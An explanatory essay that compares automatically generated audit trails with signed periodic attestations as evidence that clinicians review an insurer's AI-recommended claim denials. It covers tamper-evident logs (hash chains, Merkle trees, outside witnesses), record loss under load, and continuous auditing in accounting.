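# Can automatically generated audit trails provide trustworthy evidence of AI oversight?

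## Audit trails, attestation and what each claims to show

Organisations that let AI make or recommend decisions often promise that a person checks the results. They can support this promise with software that records each review when it takes place, or with a statement, signed by a manager every quarter or year, that the reviews took place and worked. Which of these deserves more trust depends on whether the reader wants to know that nobody has tampered with the paperwork, that a review happened, or that the review was any good.

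### One denied claim

A hypothetical health insurer uses an AI system that recommends denying some claims, and its rules require a clinician to review each of these denials before it goes out. This situation is common. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) cites a survey in which 84% of health insurers used AI or machine learning, most of them to judge whether care is necessary or to approve it in advance. The practice is widespread enough in the United States that KFF, a health-policy research organisation, has published a guide to the consumer protections around it, *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026).

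On 12 May 2026 the system recommends denying case 20618, a request for inpatient rehabilitation. Dr Moreno reviews the case and the review software writes an entry. In July her department's director signs a statement: "During the quarter ended 30 June 2026, licensed clinicians reviewed every AI-recommended denial before release, and this control operated effectively."

| | Log entry | Quarterly statement |
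|---|---|---|
| Case | 20618 | Every AI-recommended denial in the quarter |
| Model version | 3.2 | None given |
| Output shown | "Deny: inpatient care not medically necessary" | None given |
| Reviewer | Dr L. Moreno | "Licensed clinicians" |
| Time opened | 12 May 2026, 10:14:07 | None given |
| Time decided | 12 May 2026, 10:15:41 | "Before release" |
| Decision | Denial upheld | None given |
| Reason | "Criteria not met" (from a menu) | None given |
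| Writer | Review software, apart from the decision and reason | Department director |

The log entry contains more detail than the director's statement, but some writers would add to it. According to *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a technical proposal for running AI agents, the record of a human decision should also include the approver's authority and any changes the approver made. Kostakis Bouzoukas, in The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, would add the inputs that shaped the output and the instructions and settings in force at the time. He imagines a firm that uses AI to rank customer complaints. When an examiner asks about one complaint, the firm can produce an ethics statement and a governance chart, but no time-stamped record connecting the input, the output, any human review and the result. He proposes that staff regularly reconstruct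 a single recent case in a timed exercise. The insurer could at least begin such an exercise with its log entry, but not with the director's statement alone.

### Terms

The log entry in the table is one line of an *audit trail*, a time-ordered record of who did what and when. Software generates the trail automatically from an *event log*, the raw system record. For case 20618, the event log might hold forty lines, including a login, a page request, some scrolling and a click on a button marked Confirm. Somebody decided that this pattern counts as a review and wrote the code that turns it into one entry, so the label "reviewer" rests on a programmer's interpretation of a click.

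The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines an *audit log* as any chronological record of system activities. Several of its definitions of *audit trail* require a record from which someone can reconstruct the steps that led to a specific operation. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses *audit trail* more broadly, for a record that covers a model's whole life, from training data to incidents after release. This record must be *tamper-evident*, meaning that a checker can detect later changes. An investigator could use it to find out who approved version 3.2 for use on claims and who reviewed case 20618.

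The director's statement is a *periodic attestation*, a signed statement, made at intervals, that a control was in place and worked. A control is any measure an organisation takes to manage a risk. Here the control is *human oversight*, which covers arrangements that let people understand an AI system, intervene in its operation and override it. Review before release is one such arrangement. This definition roughly matches the summary of the EU AI Act's oversight article in Janssen (2026), *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*.

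*Continuous auditing* is automated testing of records at or soon after the events they describe, with results reported as they arise. Accountants developed it for financial records. *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring*, a 2025 guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), reserves the term for work by internal auditors, who are independent of the departments they examine. *Continuous monitoring* is management's ongoing check that its own controls work. For example, a claims department is monitoring when it runs a dashboard that flags denials with no reviewer, while internal audit is auditing when it runs its own script to match the trail against the letters that went out. Where management's monitoring is comprehensive, the guide recommends that auditors do less of this testing and check whether the monitoring is reliable. Writing the trail is neither activity, because it stores records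 without testing them.

"Continuous" checks can also run at intervals. The IIA advises setting the frequency by the level of risk and the business cycle, and its examples range from daily tests for duplicate invoices to monthly checks of purchase cards.

Auditors also test a control's design separately from its operation. *AS 2201* makes this distinction for controls over financial reporting, but it also applies to AI oversight. The standard comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies. To test design, the auditor asks whether the control would prevent or detect errors if people with the necessary authority and competence ran it as prescribed. To test operation, the auditor asks whether it ran as designed and whether the person running it had that authority and competence. Suppose the insurer's software holds every denial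 letter until a clinician presses Confirm. That setting is evidence of the control's design, but little evidence of how it operated in May. If the screen shows the AI's summary but hides the medical file, the design is faulty, and Dr Moreno could follow the procedure perfectly and still miss a wrong denial.

### Making the statement checkable

The director's statement needs to be more specific before anyone can test it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes each record, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The director gives a period and a class of actions, but doesn't say what counts as a review, which records would prove her wrong, or who keeps them.

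Once those details are fixed, Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action followed a policy: supported, contradicted or undecidable. Contradiction is much the easiest to reach, since one proven exception is enough, while support requires evidence that no exception has escaped the records. Auditors following the PCAOB's standard likewise need less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works. But under that standard a control can be effective despite an occasional lapse. One unreviewed denial would therefore disprove the first half of the director's sentence ("every") but might not disprove the second ("operated effectively").

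Her sentence bundles together claims about integrity, occurrence and substance, and evidence for one of them can be worthless for another.

### Integrity

Integrity is the property that a record is complete and that nobody has altered it since it was written. (Zhao uses the word only for the absence of alteration and tests completeness separately.)

The entry for case 20618 cannot, on its own, show whether it has been altered. The timestamp "10:15:41" looks the same whether the software wrote it in May or an administrator typed it in July. Cryptographic methods can expose such edits. Kainan and Hershman (2026), who work for the software company JFrog, propose a signed record of their own in *Agentic process evidence*. They concede that a valid signature does not establish that the record includes every relevant fact or that its contents are true.

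No single entry can show that an audit trail is complete. Someone has to compare the trail with a record that the review software does not write. Suppose the insurer's mailing contractor sent 6,012 denial letters in the quarter but the trail holds 6,000 entries, so twelve denials went out with no recorded review. Either nobody reviewed them or the software lost the entries. Under Zhao's rules, the mismatch contradicts the director only if there is independent reason to think that the trail captures every review. Otherwise the twelve cases are undecidable, and the auditor should report the gap in the records as a separate finding.

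The signed statement does well on the narrow part of this test. It is a single dated and signed page, and a copy in the regulator's files would expose any later change, but the copy would not show whether the statement was true. By writing "every", a word that appears in no log entry, the director personally claims that nothing is missing. In that respect the statement is stronger evidence of completeness than the trail. But it contains nothing to count, so a reader who had only the statement could not discover the twelve letters.

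### Occurrence

Occurrence means that the named person performed the recorded review action at the stated time. Auditors use the word in nearly the same way. In *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, it refers to the assertion that recorded transactions happened during a given period.

The entry provides its strongest evidence on this point. If its integrity holds, someone using Dr Moreno's account opened case 20618 at 10:14:07 and upheld the denial 94 seconds later. It doesn't show that Dr Moreno did this herself, since a colleague might have used her password or a script might have submitted the decision.

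Zhao describes a parallel case, constructed for teaching, in which a firm states that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. For one email, three records written by different systems agree: the agent's log, the mail gateway's delivery record, and an authorisation server's record that a named user approved this recipient and this attachment. For another email, the agent's own chat interface logged a confirmation under the same user's account, but the authorisation server held no approval. Zhao treats that confirmation as proof only that the interface logged it. The insurer's entry is closer to the second email, because the only evidence for it comes from the review software. A login record from a separate identity system would help, as would the date on the contractor's letter.

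The director's statement is weaker on whether the reviews took place, because she did not watch all 6,000. She may have asked her team leaders, in which case an auditor who accepts her signature is relying on inquiry, the profession's term for answers from people who should know. The PCAOB counts both written and oral answers as inquiry, but does not let an auditor conclude that a control works from the answers of company staff alone. Or she may have read a report drawn from the audit trail, in which case her statement can be no more accurate than the trail. She could, however, explain gaps in the trail. If the software failed for two days in June and clinicians reviewed cases on paper, the trail would be missing those reviews, and she would know why.

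### Substance

The substance of a review is the degree to which it could have caught a wrong output and changed the result. A review without substance is a *nominal review*, one recorded as done although nobody really examined the output.

The entry for case 20618 is only weak evidence of how carefully the reviewer examined the case. Ninety-four seconds is long enough to read a short summary but probably too short for a thick medical file. Both a careful reviewer and a hurried one would choose "Criteria not met" from the menu, and a nominal review could leave an identical entry.

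Part of this gap comes from what the insurer chooses to record. Janssen's test is whether the record contains enough to work out a true answer to the question. Whether a human could intervene depends on whether they had authority at the decision point and a usable window of time, and a bare log contains neither fact. His argument is logical, and he has designed an experiment with expert panels to test it but has not yet reported results. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a June 2026 discussion on a European Commission website, reaches a similar view from practice. One contributor, Royce Priem, points out that what a clinician saw, and whether she could still stop the action, will be lost unless a system records them at the time. The insurer could do this by logging which pages of the file Dr Moreno opened, her specialty, her power to overturn the AI, and whether the letter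 was still on hold.

None of this would show what she thought. Zhao says that even a complete set of records cannot show what the approver understood, and that seems right for any record of behaviour. An insurer that wants to know whether its reviewers catch wrong denials has to test them, for instance by having a second clinician decide the same cases from scratch. Auditors call this re-performance, and the PCAOB considers it stronger evidence that a control works than inspecting documents, observing staff or asking questions.

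The phrase "operated effectively" is a claim about substance, but the statement gives no reason to believe it. Its value as evidence depends on what the director did before she signed. If she only looked at completion rates, it adds nothing to the audit trail. If she had a second clinician re-decide 200 denials and reported the result, her statement would be better evidence of substance than 6,000 log entries.

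### Two dimensions

The audit trail and the quarterly statement differ in how often evidence appears and in who or what produces it. Evidence can also be continuous but self-reported, or periodic but automatic, although people tend to treat "continuous" as meaning "automatic" and "periodic" as meaning "self-reported".

| | At each review | Once a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Software produces it | The times and model version logged for case 20618 | An automatic count of reviews, overturned denials and median review times |
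| A person produces it | Dr Moreno ticks "I have read the full medical file" | The director's signed statement |

The tick-box needs particular care because it is an attestation stored in an audit trail. The trail records to the second when Dr Moreno ticked it, but the tick is still her word about her own work. Ojewale and colleagues deliberately store approvals, waivers and attestations as events in the same trail as the technical data. This helps investigators see who vouched for what and when, but it does not make the attestations more accurate.

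Other things being equal, evidence is also more useful when it covers more of the year, and collecting it frequently lets someone notice in May that reviews have stopped. But frequency does not make up for a poor source. The PCAOB tells auditors that obtaining more of the same type of evidence does not compensate for its poor quality. For example, 6,000 ticks from reviewers who never open the file are still poor evidence of oversight.

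Replacing a person with software removes lapses of memory and the temptation to make the record look better at the end of the quarter, but it does not remove the insurer's interest in the result, because the insurer chooses the software, configures it and usually controls the database. Auditing standards treat evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company as generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. They also require auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of information the company produces, or the controls over it. The insurer's audit trail is company-produced information in this sense, much more so than the mailing contractor's count of letters.

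An insurer that replaces the quarterly statement with an audit trail changes both how often it gets evidence and where the evidence comes from. If wrong denials then fall, the insurer cannot tell from that alone whether the improvement came from getting evidence more often or from generating it automatically.

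## What a tamper-evident log can and cannot prove

Suppose that in July, after a complaint about case 20618, an administrator at the insurer changes the time of Dr Moreno's decision from 10:15:41 to 10:35:41. Her 94-second review now appears to have taken more than 21 minutes. Cryptographers developed ways to make such edits detectable decades ago, and these methods take little computing power. But they work against an insider only if somebody outside the insurer holds a small piece of data. They also protect an entry only from the moment the software writes it.

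### Hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns a record of any length into a short string called a hash, often 32 bytes long. The same record always produces the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different records that share a hash.

In a *hash chain*, the software calculates each entry's hash from that entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. The open-source prototype by Ojewale and colleagues works this way, using the word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash for the first entry. An auditor checks the log by running a program that recalculates every hash from the start and reports the first mismatch.

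Suppose the quarter's 6,000 entries form a chain, and the administrator's edit to case 20618 produces a mismatch at entry 2,750. He can remove the mismatch by recalculating the hashes of that entry and the 3,250 after it, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second. The program will then report no errors. A bare hash chain can therefore reveal accidents and careless edits, but not tampering by a competent administrator. To detect that, someone he cannot influence must hold a hash from the original chain. The hash of the last entry in June would be enough, because it depends on all 6,000 entries. Ojewale and colleagues suggest signatures or outside timestamps for stronger protection, though their prototype stores only the chain.

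### Merkle trees

Checking a single entry in a hash chain is slow. To confirm that entry 2,750 belongs to the chain that ended in June, a regulator must work through all 3,250 later entries. In a log of 1,000,000 entries, she would need about 500,000 hashes on average, or 16 megabytes.

A *Merkle tree* solves this by combining hashes in pairs. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify such a tree for public logs of the certificates that identify websites, and illustrate it with seven entries:

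```
                 root
              /        \
           k              l
         /   \          /   \
       g       h      i       j
      / \     / \    / \      |
     a   b   c   d  e   f     |
     |   |   |   |  |   |     |
     1   2   3   4  5   6     7
```

The letters a to f are the hashes of entries 1 to 6, and j is the hash of entry 7. The software hashes a and b together to get g, then g and h to get k, and so on up to a single hash at the top, the *root*. Changing any entry alters every hash above it, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains, so the root commits the operator to the whole log.

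To show that entry 4 is in the log, the insurer sends the regulator that entry and the hashes c, g and l. She hashes the entry to get d, combines c with d to get h, g with h to get k, and k with l to get the root. If her result matches the root she already holds, the entry is in the log and unaltered. This is called an *inclusion proof*. She never sees the other six entries, which is useful when they contain other patients' medical details.

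Each extra hash doubles the number of entries that a proof can cover. Twenty hashes cover 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for a log of 1,000,000 entries takes at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A proof for the insurer's log of 6,000 entries takes at most 13 hashes, or 416 bytes.

A *consistency proof* shows that the operator has only added to the log since an earlier date. Suppose the regulator saved the root, k, when the log had four entries. The log now has seven entries, and the insurer sends her the hash l. If hashing k and l together gives the new root, the first four entries have not changed. Proofs for other log sizes can need more hashes, but Laurie and colleagues give an upper limit that works out at 21 hashes, or 672 bytes, for a log of 1,000,000 entries.

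### Changing keys and outside witnesses

Logging software often seals its entries with a secret key, so that nobody without the key can forge one. But the key usually sits on the machine that writes the log, so an intruder who takes over the machine in July could use the key to forge entries for May.

*Forward-secure* schemes address this by changing the key after each entry. Once the software seals an entry, it derives the next key from the current one with a one-way function and erases the current one. Nobody can efficiently compute earlier keys from later ones, which is how the thesis *Advanced Cryptographic Techniques for Protecting Log Data* defines forward security. The July intruder therefore finds only July's key and cannot reseal May's entries. *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001) develops schemes of this kind, with audit logs as one application.

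Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey explained in a 1999 paper on audit logs that once an intruder fully controls the machine, the system can protect what it wrote earlier but cannot guarantee that anything new is true. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) adopts the same limit. Forward security also protects much better against someone who breaks in later than against the insurer itself. If the insurer's IT department kept a copy of the first key, it can derive all the others and reseal the whole quarter's log.

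The defence against a dishonest operator is a *witness*, an outsider who holds copies of the root. The insurer could send its regulator the day's root every evening. The root is 32 bytes and reveals nothing useful about any patient. If the administrator later rewrites the entries for May, the new log will not match the roots the regulator saved. Accountants have proposed a "black box log" of the auditor's own work, which also relies on a third party. Organisations that distrust each other can act as each other's witnesses. *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* (Maniatis and Baker, 2002) proposed this for services that link their histories together, so that one service cannot rewrite its past without contradicting the others' records.

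Witnesses also help establish when an entry was made. If the root that the regulator received on the evening of 12 May covers case 20618, the entry existed by then and can't have been invented in July. This is an advantage over a quarterly statement, because a department with unreviewed cases has the most reason to fill the gaps when the quarter ends. But the root shows only the latest date the entry could have been made, not that the clock was right or that the entry was true.

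### Attacks that outside copies can stop

Deleting entries from the end of a log doesn't break its hash chain. If the administrator removes the last 40 entries of 30 June, the other 5,960 still form a valid chain, because no remaining entry refers to the missing ones. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. With a hash chain alone, their verifier missed the changes to the final event and caught the rest. They report this as 90% detection, but that figure only reflects their choice of ten positions, and an attacker would target the end of the log.

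A witness who holds the latest root and the number of entries can catch the deletion, unless the deleted entries were written after she received that root. With nightly roots, the administrator therefore has until evening to remove an embarrassing entry written that morning. More frequent roots shorten this window at a modest price. Under Bindschaedler and colleagues' assumptions, writing one root to a low-cost network built on the Ethereum blockchain costs about a quarter of a cent. Hourly roots would cost the insurer about $5 every three months on that network, compared with roughly $15,000 on Ethereum itself.

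An operator can also keep two versions of the log, each of which passes every internal check, and show a different one to each auditor. Bindschaedler and colleagues created ten such forks, and neither the chain nor the tree exposed any of them. Comparing the forked logs with roots already on the blockchain exposed all ten. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistent views can also defeat the audit in Certificate Transparency, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party unless some further mechanism exists. Auditors can counter this by comparing the roots they receive, or the operator can publish one root where everybody can see it. This requires at least two parties to make the comparison, so if only one regulator asks for the insurer's log, she has nothing to compare it with.

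An insurer that holds its own signing keys could rewrite its log, recalculate every hash and sign the result again, and all the signatures would be valid. It can reduce this risk by giving the keys to a separate department or an outside service. The auditor also needs to obtain the matching verification key independently. The prototype in Beshane's *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) follows this rule and never accepts a key merely because it came with the signature. But keeping the keys separate does not control what the insurer's software submits for signing. Beshane also says his guarantees do not cover an attacker who replaces the code, keys, logs and verifier settings together, or one who restores an older valid copy of the log. An outsider who had saved a more recent root could detect the older copy.

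A blockchain can hold those roots, but it is often not the best choice. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that its distinctive benefit is for parties who have not agreed in advance on whom to trust. For internal audit, they think a hash chain is enough if it is kept on storage that nobody can overwrite. They say a transparency log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties already have an agreed auditor. The insurer already has a regulator, so a nightly message would probably achieve most of what it needs.

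### False and missing entries

People can falsify a record on the day it is made as well as months later. No witness can detect an entry that was false when the software wrote it, such as one that a colleague made with Dr Moreno's password. The system will seal and preserve that entry just as it would a true one.

The usual countermeasure is to make the reviewer sign each decision with a key that only she holds, perhaps on a smart card. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that an approval carry a signature or token that ties the approver to the specific action, because a name is easy to type into a text field. Beshane's prototype illustrates the need for this, since it seals the user names, model names and timestamps that other programs send it without authenticating them. Dr Moreno could still lend the smart card to someone or sign without reading the file.

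Unlogged events are even harder to detect, because there is no entry to check. The insurer's trail had no reviews for twelve of the letters that were sent, yet every hash in the trail could be correct. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their system's goals because the system can protect only the events that reach it.

The insurer could configure the mailing system to refuse any denial letter without a logged review, but a clerk could still print a letter by hand. It could also keep comparing the trail with the mailing contractor's count, which would expose a gap but not explain it. For future work, Bindschaedler and colleagues propose using special hardware to certify that the recording software is an unmodified, published version. This would make the recorder harder to switch off, although they accept that actions outside the certified software could still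 go unrecorded.

A log can also lose entries without any tampering. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a system that checks an AI agent's proposed commands and writes every decision and action to a ledger. The ledger captured all events when they arrived one at a time, but it lost 9.66% of records when two programs wrote simultaneously and 31.32% when eight did. Jing then made the programs take turns and wait until each record was safely on disk. No records were lost in five repetitions at each level of load, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The software that read the ledger also skipped damaged lines without warning, so a user would not have known that the ledger was incomplete.

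The insurer's clinicians would rarely press Confirm at the same instant, so its losses should be far lower than in this stress test. But the twelve missing reviews are only 0.2% of the letters, and such a fault could plausibly account for them. A hash chain built from the surviving entries would pass every check. It therefore seems wise to test logging software under heavy load before treating a gap as evidence of misconduct, or a valid chain as evidence that the log is complete.

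### Logging designs from 2026

Researchers published several logging systems for AI in 2026, mostly combining these established methods. Few of them measured whether records go missing.

| Design | Main addition | Measured cost | Records lost under load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ojewale and colleagues | One trail for a language model's whole life, including human approvals | None reported | Not tested |
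| Beshane | A signed receipt that states whether the record is safely on disk | 16 milliseconds per request, or 0.14 without waiting for the disk | No loss rate reported |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | A structured record of each agent action, with roots on a blockchain | 0.048 milliseconds and 512 bytes per event | Not tested |
| Jing | A ledger of permissions and actions for AI agents | Writes about 4.5 times slower after the repair | 9.66% to 31.32% before the repair, none after |
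| Kainan and Hershman | A signed statement that links AI sessions to a code change | None reported | Not tested |

Software can report that it has saved a record when the record is still only in the computer's memory, where a power failure can erase it after the denial letter has gone out. Beshane's system can write the record to disk before it returns a receipt. If it doesn't wait for the write, the receipt is marked to show that. Waiting cut throughput from about 27,000 requests a second to about 242, and adding parallel workers did not help because the system writes records in strict order.

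The delay hardly matters for human review. At 242 entries a second, the system could record the insurer's whole quarter in 25 seconds, and Dr Moreno would not notice an extra 16 milliseconds at the end of a 94-second review. The delay matters much more for AI agents that take thousands of actions a second. Receipts also give people without access to the database a reason to ask for a record. If the insurer printed a receipt on each denial letter, a patient could later demand the matching entry, and the insurer would have trouble claiming it never existed.

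Beshane is fairly candid about his performance numbers. He rebuilt the system because the released prototype of an earlier version did not reproduce the performance claims in that version's paper. He ran the new benchmarks on a single computer, so they do not include network delays or failures across several machines.

The Agent Flight Recorder is closer to a record of oversight. For each action, it can store what the agent proposed, which safety rules the software applied, who approved the action and what prompt the approver saw. At 512 bytes an event, the insurer's events for the quarter would take up about 3 megabytes, not counting encrypted copies of the full content. Structured fields make the record easier to search. In one simulated incident, a text search of ordinary logs for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of which was relevant. A search of the structured field returned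 only the relevant one. Bindschaedler and colleagues wrote both the incidents and the queries, so independent investigators might see a smaller benefit.

Their tests provide little evidence about human approval. Most used synthetic events, and the five real recordings, all from a coding agent, contained 38 events, none of them an approval. The tamper tests mainly confirm that the software implements the mathematics correctly. The same is true of the tests Tallam (2026) reports for a similar audit record in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*.

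Ojewale and colleagues pay more attention to the people who make decisions. Their prototype includes a tool in which a manager enters a name, a reason and the scope of each approval. They describe the extra effort of installing it as modest but give no measurements, and they warn that continuous use could produce millions of records.

Kainan and Hershman propose a signed statement to help investigators trace a piece of code back to the AI sessions that produced it. The statement must name an accountable owner, but naming human reviewers is optional. Reviewers are identified by a login or email address, and the recording software signs the statement, not the reviewer. Their most useful idea for oversight is a gate that blocks the release of code when the statement is missing or a cited log no longer matches its hash. They describe these components but do not report how well the components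 perform in operation.

### When the answer is not in the log

A complete, unaltered and truthful log can still lack a fact that an investigator needs. Under Janssen's formal test, a record is sufficient to answer a question if some procedure can produce the correct answer from the record alone in every case within the question's scope. His criterion, which covers yes-or-no findings about specific events, requires the record to include both the legal type of the events and the relation between them that determines the answer.

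One of his examples is "Was a human able to intervene?", and the answer depends on authority and time. Two insurers could have identical log entries for Dr Moreno's review of case 20618. At the first, clinicians can overturn any denial, and the letter isn't sent until 16:00. At the second, only a medical director can overturn a denial, and the letter went out at 10:12, before she opened the case. The correct answer is yes at the first insurer and no at the second. Any procedure that uses only the log entry must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one of them.

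Janssen's minimum addition is a record of the person's authority and the period in which she could intervene. The insurer might add these fields:

| Field | Value for case 20618 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer type | Human clinician assigned to oversee the AI system | Legal type |
| Action under review | Denial of a claim recommended by AI | Legal type |
| Power to overturn | Valid from 1 March 2026, not revoked by 12 May | Relation: authority |
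| Letter release | Held until 16:00 on 12 May | Relation: time to intervene |

An auditor can now see that Dr Moreno's authority was valid at 10:14:07 and that she had almost six hours before the letter went out. Without the legal types, the auditor would know only that some account, possibly a script's, had permission and time. Without the relations, the auditor would know that a clinician looked at a denial but not whether the clinician could stop it.

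The criterion is necessary but not sufficient. Somebody could enter the wrong type, leave out inconvenient events or backdate a permission. Accurate fields could also mislead. For example, the log could correctly show that Dr Moreno has the power to overturn denials, but she may be afraid to use it if the department disciplines any clinician who overturns more than 5% of them.

The central argument is hard to dispute but close to obvious, since nobody can recover an answer from a record that doesn't contain it. Janssen accepts that the criterion may be trivial if the records in use already have both features. The criterion also assumes that the investigator has only one record, when in practice she could get Dr Moreno's authority from the personnel system and the release time from the mailing contractor. It is probably most useful as a checklist for the whole body of evidence. For example,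 it can reveal that the insurer's system stores only the current permissions, in which case nobody may be able to establish in July what Dr Moreno was allowed to do in May.

Janssen plans to give three expert panels the same cases, but had no results as of July 2026. One panel would receive a plain action log, another the log with a map of how events led to one another, and the third a record with both relations and legal types. If the panel with the plain log answered the questions about relations as well as the panel with the full record, he would count the criterion as false or trivial for that setting. He would also count how often experts answer "cannot determine". That may be the more practical finding, because an investigator who guesses from a bare log could do more harm than one who admits the log is inadequate.

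Even a positive result would not show how well the insurer's clinicians review denials. Janssen excludes statistical properties of many decisions from the criterion, which rules out the share of wrong denials the clinicians catch.

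## Continuous auditing in accounting: theory and laboratory experiments

A log is of little use as evidence until somebody tests it. Accountants have worked since the 1980s on software that tests records as they arrive, and some have carefully considered how a dishonest manager would evade it. Theory gives good reason to expect this kind of auditing to find lapses sooner than an annual audit. But the advantage disappears if the automated tests can't recognise a bad record, and experiments have so far produced little evidence that people cheat less when software checks them more often.

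### The AT&T system

Between 1986 and 1990, AT&T's Bell Laboratories developed the Continuous Process Audit System (CPAS) for the company's internal auditors. The laboratory's *Continuous Process Audit System* (1989) contrasted the method with traditional auditing. Miklos Vasarhelyi and Fern Halper's *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (1991, reprinted in a 2018 collection) brought it to a wider audience. The paper addressed how to audit huge computer systems that processed transactions in real time and left almost no paper to inspect.

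*CPAS/CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) describes how CPAS sent copies of the billing system's existing management reports to a separate workstation. CPAS then extracted figures such as the number of bills due and the number held back because of serious errors, and compared them with rules the auditors had written. One rule was that the dollars billed should equal the invoices received, minus those that failed the system's checks, adjusted for any change in the invoices held back. If the two sides differed by more than a set threshold, an alarm appeared on the auditor's screen.

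The insurer could write a similar rule for its AI-recommended denials:

letters mailed = denials recommended − denials overturned − increase in cases awaiting review

If one day in May the AI recommended 96 denials, clinicians overturned 4 and the queue grew by 2, the mailing contractor should have sent 90 letters. A count of 91 would raise an alarm that evening, when the insurer could still find the extra letter and phone the patient. The director might not hear of it before she signed her statement in July. But the count would also match if the clinicians had confirmed all 90 denials without reading them.

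Vasarhelyi also suggested testing whether staff followed a control, either by looking for electronic signatures or by scanning for certain events. A modern script that checks each denial for a reviewer's confirmation does much the same thing.

The thresholds were a hard part of the design. Vasarhelyi wanted several levels of alarm, from minor faults in the audit software to a crisis that top management should hear about. He doubted that most organisations had the data or experience to set the thresholds properly, and expected them to learn by running such a system. His team tried the prototype on two very large financial systems. To write the rules, they interviewed auditors and read old working papers, and they drew on many more experts than they had planned.

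In 1999 the Canadian and American institutes of accountants (CICA and AICPA) published a joint study with what became the standard definition of continuous auditing: a method by which independent auditors give written assurance through a series of reports, issued at the same time as the events they cover or shortly afterwards. The AT&T system, by contrast, served internal auditors and produced alarms. The 1999 definition is closer to attestation than the word "continuous" suggests, because an auditor still signs a conclusion, but does so more often and on the basis of more tests.

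Companies were slow to adopt continuous auditing. Gonzalez, Sharma and Galletta (2012), in *Continuous Auditing and Continuous Monitoring Technology Implementation*, cite surveys by three accounting firms between 2006 and 2011. Only 5% to 15% of the firms' clients had a fully working system, and another 15% to 35% had a partial one.

### Why it should beat the annual audit

The simplest argument for continuous auditing is that it allows errors to be found sooner. If a company has one audit at the end of the year, an error made on a random day can't be found for six months on average. With daily tests, it can be found in less than a day. Vasarhelyi thought that proper monitoring should let managers step in close to the event, which an audit after the fact can't do. A patient waiting for inpatient rehabilitation benefits far more from a correction in May than from one the following January.

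Auditing standards call for enough evidence of good quality, and Barr-Pulliam (2019) argues in *The effect of continuous auditing and role duality* that continuous auditing helps with both quantity and quality. Software can examine every transaction, while a traditional auditor examines only a sample. It can also draw data directly from the accounting system, so the auditor depends less on what managers choose to hand over.

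The point about quantity is right but limited, and Barr-Pulliam makes the point about quality conditional on the tools being properly designed. This is often achievable for financial records. An invoice paid twice leaves two payments in the data, and a simple rule will find them. A nominal review may leave no such trace, in which case direct access to the insurer's database doesn't help.

Vasarhelyi thought CPAS probably took more effort to set up than a traditional audit but allowed a deeper examination. Once it was running, auditors could work "by exception", intervening only when the software raised an alarm. This saves a great deal of work, but it also means that on most days the auditors look at nothing and take the absence of alarms as evidence that all is well.

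### Coverage and sensitivity

How much evidence the absence of a flag provides depends on two properties of the test. Its *sensitivity* is the share of bad records it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of good records it flags.

Suppose an organisation logs 10,000 approvals in a year and 200 of them are nominal. In a periodic audit, an experienced reviewer re-examines a random sample of 60 and has an 80% chance of recognising each nominal review in it. The chance that any one sampled approval leads to a finding is 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016. The chance that the audit finds at least one nominal review is therefore

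1 − (1 − 0.016)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.62

The organisation could instead run an automated test on all 10,000 approvals. Suppose the test is very poor, catching only 5% of nominal reviews and wrongly flagging 1% of genuine ones. It should still flag about 10 of the 200 nominal reviews, and the chance that it misses all 200 is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 29,000. It will also flag about 98 of the 9,800 genuine reviews.

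| | Random sample of 60 | Test of all 10,000 | Same test once reviewers can pass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching each nominal review it examines | 80% | 5% | 0% |
| Nominal reviews caught, on average | 0.96 | 10 | 0 |
| Chance of catching at least one | 62% | Over 99.99% | 0% |
| Genuine reviews flagged | None assumed | 98 | Up to 98 |

On these numbers, coverage is clearly better than random sampling, even counting the work of checking false alarms. If the same experienced reviewer re-examined all 108 flagged approvals, she would confirm about 8 nominal reviews, compared with fewer than 2 among 108 approvals chosen at random.

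The advantage shrinks quickly as the test becomes less sensitive, though. At a sensitivity of 1%, the test flags nominal and genuine reviews at the same rate, so its flags are no better than a random draw. At 0.5%, it still has about a 63% chance of flagging at least one nominal review, similar to the periodic sample. But each flag is less likely than a random approval to point to a nominal review, so the auditor would do better to choose approvals at random. Any claim about the share of records a system tests should also include the test's sensitivity and the rate at which it flags genuine reviews.

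Calculations like this one also assume that the test misses nominal reviews independently of each other, but a rule tends to miss the same kind every time. Suppose 20 reviewers each make 10 nominal reviews, and the software flags only approvals made in under five seconds. If one reviewer works that fast and the other 19 leave the file open while they answer email, the software finds 10 of the 200 nominal reviews, a sensitivity of 5%, all from the fast reviewer. A manager who deals with that reviewer may believe that the problem is solved.

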